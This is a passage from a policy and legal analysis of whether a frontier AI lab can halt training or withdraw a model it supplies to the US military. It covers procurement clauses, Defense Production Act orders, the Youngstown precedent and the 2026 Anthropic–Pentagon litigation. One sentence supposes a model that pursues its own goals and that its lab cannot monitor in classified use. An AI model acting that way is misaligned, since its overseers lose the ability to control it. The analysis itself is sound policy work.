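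In the same memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On its face, the term covers how the military may use a model it has, and doesn't entitle it to a successor. The term could still conflict with safety work on an existing model. Suppose a lab finds that its model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks and trains a replacement that refuses more of these requests. The department might object that the replacement no longer does everything the law allows.

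### Clauses on continuity of service

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, includes a standard clause, 52.237-3, for services that must continue without interruption. A contractor that accepts the clause must help its successor take over. If the contracting officer asks in writing, the contractor must provide handover services for up to 90 days after the contract expires, and the government pays the contractor's reasonable costs.

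The Defense Department has a stricter clause, 252.237-7023, for services it has identified as essential to a military mission. The contractor must have a plan for keeping those services going in a crisis, such as a pandemic, and must carry out the plan when the contracting officer directs it to.

Neither clause automatically binds every AI lab. The handover clause is optional, and the defense clause covers only services that officials have identified as essential. The 2025 agreements with the four labs paid for prototypes, which the Pentagon often buys through "other transactions". These fall outside most of the purchasing rules, so such a clause would apply only if the parties had agreed to include it. It is also unclear how well either clause fits a lab that hands over a copy of its model and leaves others to run it. The contractor that hosts the model looks much more like the provider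 of a continuing service than the lab does.

Where the clauses apply, a lab could not easily end its support on the day a contract expired or stop essential work during a war. But the clauses concern services the lab has already agreed to provide, so it could meet them by supporting its current model without training new ones.

### What a year of each pause would look like

Suppose a lab releases a new model every four months, and the military takes two more months to test and approve each one. On day 0, the lab releases a model that the military already has, then stops training successors. Without the halt, the next two models would have reached the classified network around days 180 and 300.

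The table compares this with a withdrawal, in which the lab ends permission to use its model on day 0 without notice and the host removes it at once. The effect of a withdrawal depends on whether the military already has another approved model on the network.

| Time since the pause began | Training halt | Withdrawal, with an approved substitute | Withdrawal, with no approved substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
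| Day 1 | The same model, working as before | Another model is available, but tools built for the old one may fail | Work that needs the model stops or returns to older methods |
| Day 30 | The same model, with no missed delivery | Staff are moving tools across and learning the new model's faults | Officials are still choosing and testing a replacement |
| Day 180 | The same model; the first successor fails to arrive | Most work has probably recovered | A replacement may be ready if its supplier already has the right clearances |
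| One year | The same model, now two versions behind where it would have been | The new model is routine, though some custom tools may be gone | Probably recovered, but an entirely new supplier could still be waiting for clearance |

If the lab halted training, the military would notice nothing for six months. If the military deployed new models within Hegseth's 30-day target instead of taking two months, it would notice the first missing model after about 150 days. A short halt would do little harm. If the lab stopped for two weeks, as OpenAI did last summer, and then resumed at its old pace, each later model would arrive about two weeks late.

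At the end of the year, the old model could still do every task it could do on day 0. Its information about recent events would be less complete, but users could give it new documents. The larger problem would be that rival labs, and perhaps foreign militaries, had better models. A government with several suppliers could switch to a rival lab's model, but it would have to test that model and move its work across.

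A withdrawal does most of its damage at the start. But in March 2026, even the sudden loss of Claude would not have directly disabled any weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to systems that could fire a weapon. Analysts would have lost the tool that summarized their data, but not the data itself. That loss could still matter a great deal during an operation, and it would do more harm if the military later gave models more independent work.

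Recovering from the loss of a model would take much longer than installing its replacement. A source close to Palantir described swapping models as "simple", but staff also have to move each connected tool separately, and any replacement needs security approval. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take "months and months and months". Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support classified projects.

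Users also have to adapt to a replacement model. People who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts cause trouble and which answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. The most expert users may lose the most because their tools are more customized.

The withdrawal in the table is also harder to carry out than the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic could cut off its customers itself. On a classified network, it would have to persuade the department and its contractors to remove the model. If they refused, the company could go to court, but the model would keep running in the meantime. So Anthropic cannot carry out alone the kind of pause that the military has most reason to fear. It can halt training on its own, and the military would have months to prepare for the consequences.

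### Terms that would keep a pause possible

A lab and a government could write a contract that allows for pauses, most simply by guaranteeing a fixed version of the model for a set period, such as two years. The host would keep the weights, and the lab would promise to leave them in place and provide technical support. Officials could then plan around the model they had, and a training halt would not threaten work in progress.

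However, such a guarantee would stop the lab from withdrawing a model it later found to be dangerous. A compromise would allow withdrawal for a serious defect, after a notice period in which the department could restrict the model's use and bring in a substitute. The lab would give up some power over old models to protect its freedom to delay new ones. That seems a reasonable trade for Anthropic, which cannot remove its model from classified networks anyway.

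The contract should also give the lab an explicit right to withhold successor models. For example, it could let the lab delay any model it has not yet delivered, without breaching the contract, if the lab judges that the safeguards are inadequate. The government could still terminate for convenience and buy from someone else.

The Pentagon might well refuse to give a lab the right to withhold future models. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. It also wants new models quickly, and a fixed version is what the judges meant by a system trapped in amber. But that right would limit the military less than a ban on certain uses of the model it already has. The department could use the current model as it wished and would know in advance that the next one might be late.

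Having several suppliers would make this risk easier to accept. Michael told the podcast that he wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". Besides signed contracts, redundancy would require a second model that the department had already approved and tested on the same tasks, and software that could switch between the two. Identical terms could also help labs that want to pause. If every contract included a right to withhold unsafe models, no lab would be at a disadvantage for requesting it.

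Both sides in the 2026 dispute accepted the need for a handover. Amodei had offered one, and Hegseth demanded that Anthropic keep providing its services for up to six months. The standard 90-day handover would have been too short, since the department still had some classified work on Claude in September. A better contract term would set a longer period and require the lab to document how its model connects to other software. The department could also prepare by keeping its own test prompts to run on any replacement.

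Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a position to insist on such terms before the company signs. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. A promise to deliver a more capable model by a fixed date should raise concern, because the policy could later require Anthropic to delay that model. A promise to keep an existing model available would raise the question of what happens if new evidence shows that the model is unsafe.

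The review would be most useful before Anthropic signed a contract, when the company could still change a delivery date without breaking a promise. But the policy does not specify what happens if the officer finds a conflict, or whether the officer can block a contract that the chief executive wants.

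## Legal powers to force a lab to keep working

A lab may be unable to pause even if its contract protects its freedom to do so, because US law lets the government place orders that a company has to accept. The main statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to supply the Korean War and which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. The Act gives the government a strong case when it wants a model that already exists, but is poorly suited to making a lab train a new one.

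### How a rated order works

Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) divides into two in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The priorities power lets the government require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells, and officials use it regularly, including to buy software. The second, much broader power lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but most of this power remains untested in court.

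The government usually uses its priorities power by placing rated orders. The president has delegated Title I authority to several departments according to the goods involved. The Commerce Department covers most industrial products and services, and it has authorized the Department of Defense, among others, to place rated orders under its rules. A rated order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the recipient must follow the regulations. The two ratings are DO and DX, and a company must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated orders.

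A contractor that receives a rated order must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. The Pentagon could therefore place a rated order with Palantir, which hosts Claude on classified networks, and Palantir would have to place one with Anthropic.

Section 700.13 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for refusing a rated order. By default, a company must accept the order and may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order, according to *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a copy of the rule from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Being busy with commercial customers is not grounds for refusal. A company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, but it must then offer the earliest date it can.

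A company may also choose to refuse in a few situations, provided it does not discriminate among customers. Three of them matter for AI, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives the official wording:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
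- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

Each of these exceptions applies only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Commerce Department, which answers to the same president as the Pentagon, could therefore withdraw an exception when a lab tried to use it. But Commerce could not give itself more power than the Act grants, so a lab that lost its exception could still argue that the Act never covered the order.

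### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Under 50 U.S.C. § 4513, anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the prison term would matter to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction under § 4556. If a lab defied the injunction, it would be in contempt of court, and a judge could impose fines that grow until it complied.

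The Act protects companies that obey its orders. Section 4557 protects them from damages and penalties for anything that results from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A lab forced to serve a model it considered unsafe could use this defense if the model then caused harm, so fear of lawsuits would be a weaker reason to resist. But in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under the Act for their settlements with veterans. The Court held that the section gives companies a defense against liability and does not promise to repay them.

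### A law that keeps expiring

The Act is still in force in early December 2026, but its compulsion powers will lapse within days unless Congress acts again. Most of the Act's powers were due to end on September 30, until a stopgap funding law moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

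Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but existing rated contracts continue. It adds that agencies can arguably place new rated orders under flexible contracts that already carry a rating. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the liability shield remains in force during a lapse.

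A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would also limit the president's use of the priorities power to responding to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. Presidents could easily meet the new condition, since they can declare national emergencies themselves, but they would have to say publicly that a lab's pause was part of an emergency.

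### Four possible orders

No court has ruled on any of the orders in this table, so the last column is a forecast based on the statute, the regulations and the few legal analyses of the February threat.

| What the government orders | Pause it would override | The government's case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supplying the current model | Withdrawal | Strong on the lab's usual terms; contested if the order removes its usage limits |
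| Deliver a finished but unreleased model | Release hold, for one customer | Fairly strong if outsiders already use the model; doubtful if only the lab does |
| Retrain a model without its limits | None, but it would undo a safeguard | Weak, with some support in the Act's definitions |
| Train a more capable model | Training halt | Weakest, and hard to enforce |

### Orders for a model that already exists

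The government's position is strongest when it wants the same model on the same terms, because the product exists, the military already uses it, and requiring a company to serve the government first is the least controversial use of the Act. On a classified network, the lab would have little to do beyond continuing to permit use of the model and provide support, which is roughly what Amodei offered to do during a handover in February.

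A lab that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would be legally safer withdrawing it from everyone, because it could then argue that it no longer supplies the item. If it cut off only the military, it would be discriminating among customers and would lose the exceptions. Even a general withdrawal might not protect the lab, because the Commerce Department could suspend the exception and the lab could switch the model back on. An order the lab had accepted before it found the defect would be even harder to get out of.

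In February the Pentagon made a more contentious demand, to use Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits. According to Rozenshtein, the government would say that it was changing only the terms, because a model with the same weights and abilities is the same product, while Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

The regulations give Anthropic some help, because a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, and a limit that applies to every customer does not treat rated orders worse than others. But if Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions on request, as Michael's account suggests, the government could argue that the limits were negotiable and therefore not part of the product.

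If the priorities power failed, the government could turn to the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right for an order that changes only the contract, although judges would be interpreting a clause that agencies have rarely used.

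One condition in Title I depends on how much the government needs the lab. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service treats this finding as a condition for using Title I in general, but the statute requires it only for controlling how a material is distributed in the marketplace. The finding would have been easier to make about Claude in January 2026, before the Pentagon had substitutes, than it is now. Even then, the condition did not fit AI models well, because copying a model costs very little and giving the Pentagon a copy takes nothing from other customers.

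A lab may not count as supplying a model that it has finished but not released. Anthropic could hardly have made that argument to the Pentagon about Mythos Preview, since it had already given selected organizations access. But labs also keep some models entirely for their own researchers, and these fit well within the exception for items a company makes for its own use. If the lab has sold the item, the exception narrows, and the lab must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold in the past two years. That rule works for machine parts, but it is hard to say what quantity means for a file that a lab can copy indefinitely.

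The Commerce Department could remove this exception too, and the government would then argue that a trained model is an existing product, even if nobody has bought it. This argument is reasonable, because the order would require the lab to hand over something it already has, with no new design work. The lab's lawyers would answer that a model without finished safeguards is an unfinished product. That answer would be much stronger if the lab had documented the remaining work before the order arrived.

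Such an order would only partly defeat a release hold, because the lab would have to give the model to the military but could still withhold it from the public. That might be tolerable if the lab was worried about criminals misusing the model. It would be much worse if the lab feared that the model would pursue its own goals, because the lab could not monitor the model in classified work.

### Orders for work the lab has not done

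The government's case is weaker when it demands something the lab does not make. Rozenshtein draws on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker reports that agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe the Act lets them force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. He disagrees and argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The default exception for items a company does not supply also supports Baker's view.

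The courts have also become less willing to find large powers in vague laws. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims authority of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used it against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine troubles the government less here than in some other cases, since Congress clearly meant the Act to compel companies. But it is still a serious obstacle to the claim that a law about priority for defense orders also covers the redesign of an AI model.

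Rozenshtein thinks retraining Claude to remove its safety limits would probably count as making a new product. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. The government could also point out that Anthropic had already adapted Claude Gov for national security customers, and describe retraining as more of the same service. But helping a model read classified documents is very different from removing limits that the company considers essential, and a court would probably recognize that.

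Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York ruled against the government in one of those cases, concluding that it wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would start with a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple. Even so, judges might hesitate to make a company build something so contrary to its product.

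The government could respond directly to a training halt by ordering the lab to train a more capable model. It would argue that training models is a frontier lab's ordinary business and that defense contractors often accept orders for equipment that does not exist yet. But those contractors have usually agreed to develop the equipment, whereas a lab that had halted training would be refusing a contract for a model with unknown abilities. Such a model fits the phrase "an item not supplied" about as well as anything could.

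Forcing a lab to develop better models would also be difficult in practice. An official can specify a tank engine and reject one that fails its tests, but it is much harder to specify a model better than any in existence, or to prove that researchers who failed to produce it were not trying. The lab would also have to reject a delivery date it could not meet, and nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a particular ability. A judge could order the lab to spend money and use its chips, but could not easily make its researchers come up with good ideas.

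The government has better ways to get a successor model, such as buying one from a rival. It could also try to allocate computing capacity to a lab that was still training, although that would rely on the less tested part of Title I of the Defense Production Act. Title III lets it offer loans, purchases and subsidies, and officials have been using that part of the Act heavily. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was drawing on a $1 billion fund for energy projects, including $42 million for a natural gas pipeline. Such funding could make one lab's training halt matter less to the military, though it would not end the halt.

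### The steel mills and the power to take over a plant

If the Act does not cover an order, the president cannot issue it on national security grounds alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger troops. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized the seizure.

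Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* is the standard framework for analyzing such disputes. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when Congress opposes it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. That power would be close to its strongest for an order to keep supplying an existing model, because Title I plainly covers orders for existing products. It would be much weaker for an order to train a new model. *Youngstown* is also the Supreme Court decision closest to the argument about dependence. Truman argued that soldiers needed steel and that production was about to stop, but the Court did not accept that need as a substitute for a statute.

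Two statutes allowed seizures in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that title and the Act's powers over labor disputes expire in 1953. The other, from the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force at 50 U.S.C. § 3816.

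Under that section, the president can place a compulsory order when prompt delivery is in the interest of national security. If the company refuses, fails to deliver on time, or will not sell at a reasonable price, the president may take possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. Willful refusal can bring up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The president can use this power in peacetime, while a similar provision in Title 10 of the US Code applies only in wartime or when war is imminent.

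The order has to be for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. That condition is hard for a general-purpose model to meet. Claude's commercial versions are available to almost anyone, and even Claude Gov is for intelligence agencies as well as the military. A model that a lab built only for the Pentagon, with defense budget money, might qualify. It is also unclear whether "articles or materials" includes a service that a lab runs for its customers.

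If the government seized a lab's weights, it could probably keep the current model running with help from a cloud company. It has less need to do this on classified networks, where contractors already run the model. Training a successor would be harder, because the government would need the lab's researchers, and much of the computing equipment it would want to seize belongs to other companies.

### Free speech and the right to resign

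Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment to resist forced retraining. Rozenshtein writes that if how a company trains its model is an editorial choice, then making it remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would compel it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by online platforms about which posts to show are protected speech. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends to algorithms, and scholars disagree about whether it covers AI training.

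The free-speech argument fits some orders better than others. An order to retrain the model would change what it says about moral questions, which somewhat resembles editing. An order to keep supplying the model would not change its answers. An order to build a more capable model might leave the lab free to choose the model's values, so the lab would have to object to being made to speak at all. A lab would be unwise to rely on this defense alone because the law is so unsettled.

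Employees' right to quit has much stronger legal protection. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944) the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that punished workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. A rated order binds the company, so researchers could still leave, but executives who stayed in their jobs could be punished for defying it.

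Mass resignations would have little immediate effect on a model already in use, but they could ruin a training run. The specialists who design and supervise training runs are hard to replace, especially if a lab has stopped for safety reasons and many of its staff agree with the decision. Nobody can be sure how many would resign, because they would have to give up pay and perhaps valuable shares. Resignations will become a weaker protection against a government order as models take over more of the research. A lab whose models could do all its researchers' work could lose most of its staff and still fill the order.

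### What the government has tried

The government has used only the mildest power in the Defense Production Act on AI labs. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under Title VII, which covers information gathering, requiring labs to report on training, safety tests and the protection of model weights. The order has since been rescinded, but the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Even so, requiring a lab to report on its work is a much smaller demand than requiring it to keep building models.

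Hegseth went much further on February 24, when he threatened to use the Act if Amodei did not agree to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. He was vague about the legal basis, but Rozenshtein inferred from press reports that he meant Title I. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude and did not involve a pause, so nobody had to decide whether the Act could end one.

If an order had followed, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and within days asked a court to block it. The effect would depend on the kind of pause. A withdrawal would end at once, at least until a judge intervened. If the lab had to hand over an unreleased model, the harm might be irreversible, since the military would have the file before the court ruled. A few days of forced training would produce nothing useful.

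Anthropic refused, and the government did not issue an order. It instead labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and so chose to stop buying Claude rather than force the company to supply it. The use of Title I to compel an AI lab therefore remains a threat that no lab has had to test in court, and no official appears to have even threatened to use the plant takeover law.

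A threat can still work without a court's approval. Baker writes that the availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage", and a lab with less money or a weaker legal position than Anthropic might have given in. Several of its competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, though they may have had commercial reasons. The one lab known to have faced the threat directly did not give in, which is evidence that labs won't always yield, but it is only one case.

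Using the Act this way would also be politically risky. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. A president who used Title I to end a safety pause would soon have to ask Congress to extend the same powers, and Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles renewal.

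## How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in 2026

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government spent more than six months replacing Claude, partly during a war. The dispute also led to two conflicting court rulings. It is the clearest case so far of how a government treats a frontier lab that it relies on when the lab refuses its terms. But it is only indirect evidence about pauses, because Anthropic was refusing two uses of a model that the military already had.

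### From contract talks to a ban

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, the department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In emails to Michael, who led the talks for the department, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

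Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 9 made the demand general policy. The private talks stayed polite, but both sides argued in public. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

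Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and similar users. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

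Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5, while the appeals court dates it to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic sued on March 9.

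### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. The statutes look alike but differ in whose conduct they cover, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
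| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the government must fear | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of an information technology product |
| Where a supplier sues | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin blocked the designation on March 26 and ruled it unlawful on August 27 | The court left the designation in force on April 8 and upheld it on September 25 |

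Lin's March order froze the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation, but the department did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names the judges as Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later decided the appeal. According to a case summary of the proceedings, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The department could therefore keep excluding Anthropic all year, despite Lin's order.

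In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The designation rested entirely on a four-page memorandum that Michael finished one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The department's rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. The statute requires a record of the milder measures the department considered, but nobody had made one. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

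A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The judges cited the model's built-in refusals and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. That dispute had left the department unsure how the model would perform. Lin had considered a similar episode and noted that Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

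The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority held that it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. Her explanation is convincing for the social media posts and the ban on all commercial dealings, neither of which the department needed in order to change suppliers. But the majority's explanation is plausible for the narrower exclusion from military contracts. Michael's email suggests that an agreement on terms could have ended the dispute, which would be strange if he really feared sabotage but makes sense if the contract was the problem.

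Both cases may continue. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's August ruling. The government's earlier appeal, against her March order, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Pentagon had also reaffirmed its designation on June 3, and *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge that decision too. The September ruling covered both petitions.

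Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's October request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The full court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

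### Could the government exclude a lab for pausing?

The answer depends mostly on how judges read the verbs "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 Act. Under the Act, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that any person may manipulate a product's production, distribution, maintenance or retirement, among other stages, to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, so the Act should cover only people with bad motives.

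The majority relied on dictionary definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean just arrange, operate or control skillfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic. The judges looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

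Henderson dissented on this point. She read the Act as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's approach, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable automatically becomes a risk. Frazier (2026) objects similarly in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

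Neither opinion decided whether a safety pause would count. The table gives predictions of how each reading would apply to four things a lab might do openly for safety reasons.

| What the lab does | Majority's reading | Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies an update that refuses more requests | Very likely covered, since built-in refusals were central to the ruling | Not covered |
| Withdraws a model in use | Probably covered, because the lab controls the product's retirement and denies its use | Not covered |
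| Keeps a finished model from the military | Arguable, because the department has not yet put the model into its systems | Not covered |
| Stops training new models | Hardest to fit, because there is no new product whose use the lab could deny | Not covered |

So the ruling is more dangerous for a lab that makes its model safer than for one that stops training. Retraining a model to refuse risky requests is almost exactly what the majority objected to. Halting training would leave the installed model unchanged, but the government could still describe it as a failure to maintain that model. The majority's remark about systems "trapped in amber" would support that argument, since the majority counted regular new versions as part of what the military needs.

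The Act also has limits that would matter if a lab paused development. The head of the agency must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. If a lab halts training, an obvious milder measure is to keep using its current model and buy a second one elsewhere. Excluding the lab would not produce a newer model, and the agency would lose the one that still works. But the majority gave the department extra deference on national security, so a lab could not count on judges to examine such a finding closely.

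A lab would also struggle to defend a pause as free speech. The majority rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because it saw the dispute as a refusal to accept a contract term, and a decision to stop supplying something looks even more like ordinary business conduct. A lab would have a better argument if officials punished it for what it said about the pause, especially before a judge who agreed with Lin.

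Henderson's reading would protect an announced pause because the lab would be acting openly. Neither reading would protect a lab that secretly weakened a model while telling the military that nothing had changed, so a lab that wants legal protection has good reason to pause publicly and explain why.

At the May hearing, two of the judges also raised concerns that apply to every frontier lab's model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried about Anthropic's model being unpredictable and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If these problems, combined with a loss of trust, are enough to justify the label, the department could use the same reasoning against any lab it falls out with.

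In its rehearing petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. "Unchecked" is a little strong, because the Act requires certain findings, but the ruling makes those findings easy to justify.

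Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the government will not have to buy from a lab that pauses. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. A designation also lets the department keep a lab out of its contractors' work and publicly label the lab a danger.

### How hard Claude was to replace

Replacing Anthropic was difficult for the Pentagon, but the difficulty was temporary. After the president announced the ban, the military kept using Claude during the war with Iran because the phase-out period allowed it.

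| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Claude is the only frontier model on classified networks |
| May 1 | 63 | The department announces classified-network agreements with other suppliers |
| June | About 94 to 123 | About two-thirds of the transition is complete |
| September 1 | 186 | The 180-day removal period ends, counting from March 5 |
| September 10 | 195 | About 90% of the classified workload has moved, according to Michael |

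The department narrowly missed its own deadline. It moved roughly two-thirds of the work in the first three or four months and less than a quarter in the next three. The June and September figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but a slowdown would make sense if staff moved the easy tasks first and left the heavily customized ones until last. If a lab has supplied a government for years, most of its work might therefore be quite easy to replace and a small part very hard.

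These percentages measure only how much work moved. If a tool that an analyst had built around Claude worked less well with ChatGPT, the department could still count that work as moved. The figures also leave out the cost of testing the new models and retraining staff. So the Pentagon showed that it could replace Claude in about six months, but it is much less clear whether its analysis got worse during that time, or by how much.

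The planned launch of Claude on GenAI.mil, which had started the talks, fell through. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations were supporting Anthropic, but their claim is plausible because contractors had built Claude into their products while the department still approved of it.

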